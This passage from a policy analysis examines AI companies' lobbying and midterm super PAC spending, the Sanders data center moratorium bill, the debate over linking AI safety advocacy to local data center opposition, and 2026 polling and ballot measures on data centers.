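Altman's record is less consistent. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. OpenAI's proposals of late 2026 are close to the licensing he first supported.

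OpenAI risked little by supporting a license in 2023, because Congress was nowhere near requiring one. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favored regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Trade associations make this easier, because a company can praise regulation in a hearing while an association it helps to fund works against the bill. These associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and large companies often have more control over them than small members do.

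A better test is how a company responds when a bill with real obligations is close to becoming law. California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks instead. Anthropic asked for changes. After legislators dropped a proposed new agency and limited when the state could sue before any harm occurred, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

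These positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that big developers want strict rules as a barrier to entry. SB 1047 would have regulated them and exempted most startups, yet three of the largest opposed it. Startup investors opposed it too, partly because they feared it would discourage the release of open models that small companies depend on. Anthropic's role is more ambiguous, since it made the bill weaker but also more likely to become law.

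A voluntary agreement gives companies an easier way to show that they take safety seriously. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure. Critics of weak rules would expect an industry to prefer this kind of agreement and to cite it as a reason for Congress not to act. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for binding rules in November, so at least those two companies have not treated the accord as a substitute for legislation.

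### The election money

Only four of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence. One cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's announcement that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". In August 2025 the firm became a main backer of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the approach to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a very large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

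Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, says the network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The network has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

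Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported about $50 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money for the network's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors. The FEC figure is a more reliable measure of what the super PAC had received.

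A rival network, Public First, formed some months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million. Sledge notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction may have a limited effect, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns. Public First also has a disclosure problem. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker and so a weak source, attributes another $30 million of the nonprofit's money to undisclosed donors.

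The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Sledge's analysis of FEC records finds that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a slightly higher total for his race, with $8 million spent against him and $15 million for him. On either count his supporters spent more than his opponents, but he lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Bores's narrow defeat doesn't show that its advertisements decided the outcome.

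The victory also had drawbacks for the network. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

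Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections, mostly in safe seats, although it had recently reported $34 million in cash. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and jobs. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, offers another explanation, which is that the network thought primaries gave it a better chance to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so both explanations may be right.

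Later totals are higher and harder to compare. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, but the second figure comes from Public First itself. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that CNBC, using FEC filings up to October 20, counted about $34 million from Leading the Future and $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards. CNBC counted only spending on federal candidates and appears to have included some groups outside Public First, which would explain why its total for the primaries is higher than Sledge's.

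Even the FEC records do not always show where the money went. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group. The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission hid the recipients of more than 90% of their spending by routing it through newly formed Delaware companies.

Leading the Future's money did not buy reliable support. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But it can achieve much of what it wants without a majority, because stopping or diluting a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. A federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation would need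 60 votes in the Senate. This gives advocates of weak rules an advantage even when the public is against them.

### A divided industry

Neither the view that the industry wants strict rules nor the view that it wants none fully explains the fight between the two networks. Because Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, R Street's theory predicts that it would oppose expensive regulation, but the theory does not predict Brockman's $25 million donation. He is president of one of the two companies that Sacks calls a duopoly, and he financed a network that worked to defeat a candidate who wrote a safety law. The opposite view, that the industry wants no rules, easily explains his donation and the opposition to SB 1047. It explains Anthropic less well, since the company is paying to promote regulation while its chief executive asks for a law that could block its own models.

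The two views of capture can also describe the same law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would have to spend money to catch up. Such a law would be weak on safety because it would not restrain the company that proposed it, and it would raise rivals' costs, as R Street fears, so both groups of critics should oppose it.

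A split industry makes that kind of law harder to pass quietly, because a rival with different practices has a reason to point out whom the law favors. The split helps less when the two sides agree. Both networks promote AI and get much of their money from people in technology, so neither has much reason to campaign about electricity bills or lost jobs.

R Street and Sacks would answer that Anthropic, by financing advocates of regulation, is Yandle's bootlegger paying the Baptists directly. They could add that most of the experts in 2024 ignored competition because the leading developers did not yet have much business to protect. They might also say that Brockman's network wants a federal law of its own, which would spare national companies from following dozens of state laws.

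Finally, they could deny that the absence of a law counts as capture. Stigler was writing about firms that use the state's power to compel, and an unregulated company can still lose customers to a newcomer. This is a reasonable objection to the word "capture", but it doesn't reduce the risk from dangerous models. It also doesn't explain why three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, which would have exempted most of their smaller competitors, or why Anthropic came round to the bill only after legislators had weakened it.

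## The dispute over using data center opposition for AI safety

Anger about data centers has probably cost AI companies more than any safety law has. Data Center Watch, which Brookings cites, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. People who want to restrain advanced AI disagree about what to do with this movement. Some would join it and use its strength to win rules on AI models. Others would keep safety policy separate and ask for narrow laws on the most dangerous models.

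### What the moratorium bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders tried to combine the two causes in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill's findings open with ten items about prominent people in technology and business. Nine concern what AI and automation might do, such as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Only the tenth is about a data center, which Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana.

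The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, and work already under way would have to stop. Existing facilities could keep running, so developers could still train models in them, and the companies that own them might gain an advantage over rivals that own none.

A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it uses liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. A 25-megawatt site that processes bank payments on liquid-cooled servers would therefore fall under the halt even if it ran no AI.

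The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that share the companies' wealth with the public;
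- new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

Those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so no agency or court could decide that Congress had done enough. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The bill would give safety advocates leverage by changing who needs the votes. Supporters of a safety law now need 60 senators and, in practice, the president. Under the moratorium, companies that wanted to build data centers would need that support, and safety advocates could ask for something in return.

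The bill would also ban exports of chips, and of equipment containing them, for AI data centers or large-scale AI work in any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require Congress to pass. The sponsors say this would stop a global race. Few countries, if any, have such laws on AI approval, job displacement and union labor all at once, so the ban would at first cover allies as well as China. The ban also has no end date and would continue after construction resumed in the United States.

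The energy secretary would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's water and power use, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The required topics do not include which models a site trains or how many chips it holds, both of which a regulator of dangerous models would want to know.

In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance. By June, the House version had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It may be received more favorably then, because Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also called for a national moratorium.

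### Reasons to join the movement

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, supports a national halt for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* explains that a town that refuses a data center may still pay for one nearby, because a new grid connection can raise bills across a utility's whole region. Developers can also move a project a short distance, as one did after meeting opposition in Memphis. It took the project across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected people who breathe the same air. A national halt would give states and utility commissions time to write rules that apply more widely. AI Now makes a similar case for halts by states in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*.

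AI Now wants the federal halt to have a time limit and any accompanying federal rules to let states set stricter ones. It praises the Sanders bill as a strong example, but the bill sets no time limit and does not protect state laws from being overridden.

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone argue for a more tactical alliance. They would tolerate parts of a moratorium, even though they don't think it is good policy in itself, if it strengthened the political bloc against AI companies and gave them a stake in that bloc. A safety advocate might, for instance, ask a county commissioner to add a clause on untested models to a data center ban. The county may have no power to enforce it, but the fight over the clause would make people ask what an untested model is. A clause in a statewide ballot measure could raise the same question among millions of voters, even if the measure failed.

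AI safety advocates are few, so they need allies. About 200 people attended a March protest in San Francisco that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Data center opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on a single day in July, although Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) found that some drew only about a dozen people.

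Humans First, the group that coordinated the July protests, employs Alex McCoy to build support on the left. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will legislate on AI and that the constituencies that organize will shape the result. He sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of the same problem that worries safety advocates, which is that a few executives and investors are accountable to nobody.

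### Reasons to keep safety policy separate

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, shares many of Sanders's concerns but thinks his bill is the wrong way to address them. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she describes it as an attempt to pause AI's capabilities by regulating buildings to limit compute. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction in the region continued. The bill's export ban is meant to prevent this, but Purser objects that it would use America's leverage over chips for domestic labor and environmental goals.

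She also thinks that so many conditions make Congress less likely to deal with any of them. She would prefer separate laws for stronger chip export controls, whistleblower protection, better unemployment insurance, and a public institute with authority to evaluate frontier models.

Some safety advocates objected on similar grounds when Sanders announced his plans. They argued that laboratories would respond to a halt by getting more out of the chips they already had, so even a year-long halt might delay the most advanced models by only a few months. They preferred to put their political effort into domestic safety rules and a treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring the compute in data centers.

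A delay also helps only if somebody uses the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that the conflict will probably continue unless officials use a moratorium to gather data, make projects more transparent and get legislators, companies and residents to work together. For AI safety, the equivalent would be writing an approval law and hiring people who can test models. The Sanders bill makes the law a condition for ending the halt, but it provides no money for testers and sets no timetable.

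### Would safety become a partisan cause?

Opposition to data centers crosses party lines more easily than most causes. According to Spotlight PA (2026), conservative Republicans are closer to Democrats on local data centers than moderate Republicans are. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin attacked his opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub.

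Some of the same conservatives also want rules for models. In May, more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon and the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, sent him a letter urging him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their request is close to the first condition in the Sanders bill. Kremer chairs Humans First. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* notes that people from established AI safety groups also signed the letter. Trump then signed an order that lets developers share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release but does not require them to. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

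Kremer and some other organizers told Reuters that they opposed halts like the one in New York. An undated web page that appears to be a Humans First draft, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, also rejects a national moratorium. Safety advocates who endorsed the Sanders bill might therefore lose their conservative partners. The bill, which requires union labor and shared wealth, poses a greater risk of partisanship than working with opponents of data centers does. Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could make safety a "left" issue, though she acknowledges that it could also prompt Republicans to think harder about AI policy.

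People on the left do not always agree either. Understanding AI describes Democratic primaries in which safety advocates and Sanders's allies backed rival candidates. It also quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant as saying that some people in the labor movement found Sanders's warnings about human survival alienating. These people think companies exaggerate AI's progress, whereas safety advocates worry because they believe the progress is real. Socialists also disagree about moratoria. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) saw a promising working-class coalition in the local campaigns, while Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) called blocking construction a tempting shortcut that would not give the public control over AI.

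Humans First also shows that an alliance can look like a trick. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* describes an article in which Jordan Schachtel, an industry supporter, claimed that a few AI safety activists had started the group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them. Elon Musk and David Sacks publicized the article. The New Republic considers what the activists did ordinary coalition building, and even Schachtel conceded that the conservatives' doubts about AI might be genuine. But the accusation, called "Built to Deceive", would have been harder to make if the activists' role had been well known from the start.

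### Can anger about water become support for model rules?

In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting to oppose a billion-dollar data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than 100 spoke, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township halted data center development for six months, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI, which describes the case, doubts that people who win such a fight will go on to argue about AI in general. Opponents win fairly often. In 2025, about 40% of the projects that met local opposition were canceled, according to the news outlet Heatmap.

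Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact and is also worried about advanced AI, thinks the movement is mostly about data centers themselves. He cites a Heatmap poll in which people explained their opposition in their own words, and very few mentioned anything like the dangers that concern safety advocates. Brookings, in its commentary on the blocked projects, argues instead that data centers have become a proxy for what people think of AI because they are its most visible part.

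Both can be right about different people. Eva Cardona, who organized a July protest in Tyler, Texas, told Reuters that the rapid growth of unregulated AI had alarmed her and that she wanted to do something "more hands-on" than post on Facebook. Kremer has said the technology could wipe humanity off the planet. But Reuters reported that the July organizers demanded transparency, environmental protection, union jobs and other local benefits, and a way to hold developers to their promises. None of these demands concerned AI models, although the leaders of Humans First had asked Trump for model testing two months earlier.

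The wider coalition has similar priorities. In December 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter from many organizations, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), which begins with energy, water and electricity prices before turning to lost jobs and social instability. By June, the group had published *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A coalition that large could help pass a safety law, but its members joined to stop construction, and many would need persuading to work for anything else.

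Concern about jobs has carried over to support for a bill on dangerous AI models at least once. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from using digital replicas of its members without consent, and a year later it endorsed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks from AI. But a union has permanent staff who can study a bill and speak for its members, while a group that forms to stop one data center may dissolve once it has won.

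Masley also worries that a moratorium could take the place of a safety law. Voters may regard the candidate who wants to ban data centers as the toughest on AI, even if another would regulate the models. A legislator who has passed a moratorium can claim to have dealt with AI, which makes the next proposal look unnecessary. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support the local campaigns but think that the focus on buildings obscures the wealth and political influence that AI companies are accumulating. (The second author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) A movement might stop dozens of data centers and leave the leading companies as powerful as before.

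### The cost of repeating bad statistics

Masley has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centers. One influential headline suggested that a data center's water use had made people's taps run dry, but the article was about the building's construction, not the water it used in operation. Many people also wrongly believe that each chatbot question uses a bottle of water. He thinks AI safety depends on convincing people of things that already sound extreme, so its advocates must be careful with simple facts. Bad figures may also attract supporters who leave when they learn the truth, or persuade people to avoid AI products and therefore never notice how capable the products have become.

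He knows of no AI safety group that spreads these claims, but advocates still have to decide whether to correct allies who do. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that advocates need to take "side roads" and seek out people who are worried about data centers. They can do that without using false statistics, but they may become unwelcome at rallies if they correct every false claim they see on a sign.

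Refusing to join the opposition to data centers can also damage credibility. A contributor to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, an online discussion, argued that people who say AI might kill everyone confuse the public if they then oppose a data center moratorium. There is little direct evidence for this claim or for Masley's, and they concern different audiences. A congressional aide who catches an advocate using a false water figure has good reason to distrust that advocate's estimate of the risk from bioweapons, and narrow laws depend heavily on such aides' trust. A resident at a town meeting may be more puzzled by an expert who warns of extinction but won't object to a nearby data center.

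Advocates can avoid much of this by choosing their claims carefully. Claims about electricity are easier to defend than claims about water, because data centers use a great deal of electricity and utilities sometimes pass the cost of upgrades on to all customers. Still, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it is "far from clear" that data centers are to blame for higher rates. National water figures are also a poor guide to local effects. Reuters reports that a proposed data center in the desert of Imperial County, California, could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. Residents can ask whether the county can spare that much water, without claiming that data centers are depleting the national supply.

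### What would remain after a concession

Companies and governments have begun to respond to complaints about electricity and local control. Microsoft and other large companies have pledged not to pass higher rates on to other customers, and the Ratepayer Protection Act had advanced in the House by late July. Axios reports that Pennsylvania's new restrictions cover energy costs, community involvement, jobs, transparency and the environment. If measures like these satisfied most protesters, the movement could end before Congress voted on a single rule for AI models.

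State and local halts can also end this way. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year while officials look for ways to address concerns about how data centers operate, and it will expire whether or not AI models have become safer. AI Now gives another example, a halt on new data center connections to AEP Ohio's power grid that lasted until July 2025. That halt gave the utility no say in what customers trained with the electricity.

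The Sanders bill deals with this problem by keeping its moratorium in place until all of its conditions are met. A law that protected households from higher electricity bills would not end the moratorium unless Congress also created a system for approving AI products. But the conditions would be tied together only after the Sanders bill became law. If Congress passed a popular electricity law first, residents who cared mainly about their electricity bills would have less reason to support the moratorium, and the demand for AI product approval would lose their backing.

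Concessions may not satisfy everyone, though. One speaker in Howell Township said the data center would destroy the rural character that residents loved, and no discount on electricity would fix that. People who fear for their jobs or distrust big technology companies would also still have reason to protest. The movement might then shrink but focus more on AI itself, which would suit safety advocates better than its size suggests.

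### Where the two sides really differ

The two sides agree on some points. AI Now and Masley both think that local bans often just move construction elsewhere. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if no company built the blocked data centers anywhere else. Purser also thinks that if Congress wants to protect communities from harm by data centers, it should do so in a separate law.

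McCoy and the writer Anton Leicht, both interviewed by Transformer, disagree about whether a narrow safety law can pass without a mass movement behind it. McCoy thinks that experts who rely on private access to officials will lose to the industry's money. Leicht thinks that the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could waste both. The Congress that opens in January 2027 will provide some evidence. If a bill on testing frontier models gets 60 votes in the Senate without any data center provisions, the argument for using a moratorium as leverage will be much weaker. If bills on electricity pass while model testing stalls, McCoy's case will be stronger.

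The two sides also make different predictions about local activists, which researchers could test fairly cheaply by following groups for a year after they defeat a project. If many of the groups went on to lobby for model testing, Masley would have reason to reconsider. If nearly all dissolved or moved on to the next construction site, advocates of an alliance would have to explain how it helps safety. Researchers could also check whether legislators who voted for moratoria were more or less likely to support safety bills afterwards. They would need evidence from outside New York, which passed its AI safety law before its moratorium.

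Masley has said that a national moratorium might be good policy if it came with strict export controls that kept China from catching up. The Sanders bill contains a national halt and a ban on chip exports that would cover China, so he and its supporters disagree partly about whether local anger will ever produce such a law. Republican co-sponsors for both parts of the bill would suggest that it might, while more county bans with no national bill behind them would suggest that it won't.

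## What the public objects to and which rules have followed

Concern about AI, its salience (the weight an issue has in a person's vote) and support for particular rules are different things, but politicians and commentators often take a high figure for one as proof of the others. For example, a voter can dislike the data center planned near her town and want independent experts to test AI models, yet choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In 2026, most Americans opposed data centers near them, but polls differed widely on how much that affected their votes. Support for AI safety rules was already broad in 2025.

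### What people dislike about data centers

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers on March 2–18, 2026. It asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose. Gallup's release *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of adults were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

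In April, Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their views in their own words. (The Verge Today (2026) reports samples of 1,000 adults in March and 2,054 in April.) Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including water (18%) and energy (18%). Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth were worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were to AI itself, which could include concerns as different as lost jobs and loss of control.

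Electricity bills were more prominent in a fall survey. TrueDot.ai questioned 1,952 registered voters in late October, and the pollster Alex Lundry reports the results in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), a review of the campaign's surveys. The biggest worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. Voters' priorities may have changed during the campaign, or the two pollsters may have asked in different ways. Either way, only a minority gave AI itself as their reason for opposing data centers.

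In the Pew poll that R Street cites, far more people rated AI's risks as high than rated its benefits as high. But someone who rates the risks as high can still oppose a nearby data center because of the noise.

### Why two polls disagreed

Two months after Gallup's poll, Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI laboratories and startups, got a very different result. From May 10 to 20, it surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels, with extra respondents in five states that have data center projects. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it. Yet 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16% opposed one, 27% took neither side and 8% didn't know.

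Part of the gap probably comes from the answer options. Gallup offered no middle option, and 98% of its respondents took a side. In Milltown's question about a local data center, 28% neither supported nor opposed it. Even if all of them had chosen "oppose" when forced to decide, opposition would have reached only 62%, nine points below Gallup's figure. Removing the middle option also doesn't explain why support was 11 points lower in Gallup's poll, since it gives supporters no reason to change sides. Gallup's question mentioned AI, which may have put some people off, and its sample covered all adults, not just registered voters on online panels.

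Milltown's clients are a reason to be careful with its results, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which does not advise AI companies, found in a survey ending in March that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 22 points below Gallup's figure for the same month. The center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition had risen to 61% in its next survey, of 1,320 adult citizens, from June 16 to July 19. By November, opposition was 76% in both the NBC and CBS exit polls.

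People also object more to data centers closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

Milltown's results on local construction and on a moratorium are compatible, because a person might accept a data center nearby but want construction to wait until officials settle who pays for the power. Support for a pause may also be stronger where there is more building. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban.

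Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home. Axios takes this as a sign that people are expressing anger about AI by opposing data centers. It could equally mean that they have heard about higher bills elsewhere and don't want the same to happen to them.

### How much it mattered in the election

The NBC exit poll is the main evidence that AI decided votes in November. In the poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers an important factor in their vote for Congress, with 23% choosing "crucial" and 33% "major". Because the question combined AI with data centers, the results don't separate people angry about a substation from people afraid of human extinction. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the result as being about data centers, while Lau and colleagues see an apparent mandate for AI policy but find its shape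 unclear.

Respondents could also rate any number of issues as important. Lundry notes that government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) scored higher. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter of voters called AI data centers crucial. When TrueDot made people choose one issue, only 3% chose data centers, which ranked 14th of 15.

TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that second half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and would benefit from a low number, but because the split was random,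 the 24-point difference is good evidence that the wording changed people's answers. It is not evidence of which figure is more accurate.

People's votes are a better guide to how much the issue mattered to them than their explanations of those votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one (62%, by Lundry's account), but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Evidently, the issue did not matter enough to make them switch parties.

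Campaigns clearly thought data centers could sway some voters. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, counted $173 million of spending on data center ads during the general election (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Democrats spent $140 million of that and Republicans $28 million. Almost all the ads were negative, and AdImpact could not identify one that made an openly positive case for data centers. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

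Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so such heavy spending shows that the message works. The group campaigns against large technology companies, but this is a fair point. The group counted 136 races with ads about "tech accountability". Most of the ads linked technology companies and data centers to living costs or corruption, and a few warned about the dangers of AI. The success of an ad about electricity bills is weak evidence of which AI law its viewers want.

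Social media ads became more hostile to data centers as the election approached. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) covers 20,751 ads from January 1 to October 24. In January, 42% of the ads supported data centers and 31% criticized them, but by October 3% were supportive and 57% were critical. From late July, 30% of the ads mentioned large corporations, 24% energy, 17% the environment and 15% water. Pew's listed topics do not include the safety of AI models, so these figures do not measure how often the ads raised it.

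The results of individual races are even harder to interpret. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, but Abbott had already announced a halt himself. In a wider analysis of the exit polls, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump, whose party suffered because voters were unhappy about the economy. Lundry calls it an "affordability election" in which voters could reject data centers but not the price of groceries. Resentment at being ignored seems to have mattered too, since 28% of respondents in TrueDot's survey said politicians not listening had affected their vote.

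### The local ballot measures

Americans had voted on 47 data center measures in 2026 as of November 3, according to a scorecard from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site for elections (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). Ballotpedia counted 41 measures on November 3 itself, and voters favored limits in 40 of them. Voters had decided the other six earlier in the year, all in favor of limits (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). News reports give a total of 41 or 47 depending on whether they include those six.

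Lundry's own tracker also counted 47, but for November 3 alone, and it included seven moratoriums in Maine, where Ballotpedia listed three. Maine does not publish results for local questions, so the tracker got them from each town, according to its website, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Lundry may have found votes that Ballotpedia missed, but Ballotpedia's 41 is the better-supported figure for election day because National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same number and reports that all 41 have been counted. Both lists have the same single exception, in Harwood, North Dakota.

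Some accounts also misdescribe what people voted on. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, refer to 47 moratoriums, but most of the measures were not moratoriums. Crowell & Moring says that voters "passed" more than 40 restrictions, but they approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The defeated measures included four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, which voters overturned by about 80% even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

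None of the types of measure on Ballotpedia's list regulates AI models. Many of the restrictions in the Midwest apply to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. A developer could train a dangerous model at a 20-megawatt site without reaching that limit, while a 100-megawatt site used only to answer customer-service questions would exceed it. National Law Review suggests that owners of existing facilities may charge higher rents because they will face less new competition, so some incumbents could gain from the bans.

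About 260,000 people voted on the measures Lundry tracked, mostly in places where somebody had proposed a data center or feared that one was coming, so the votes don't represent national opinion either. Voters were also less keen on procedures than on bans. The side favoring restrictions averaged 81% when voters were asked whether they wanted data centers, but 51% on rules such as requiring a public vote or adopting zoning. This difference may be chance, because only five of the measures were procedural, one of them Harwood's. It should still worry safety advocates a little, since audits and incident reports are procedures too.

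### Support for rules on AI models

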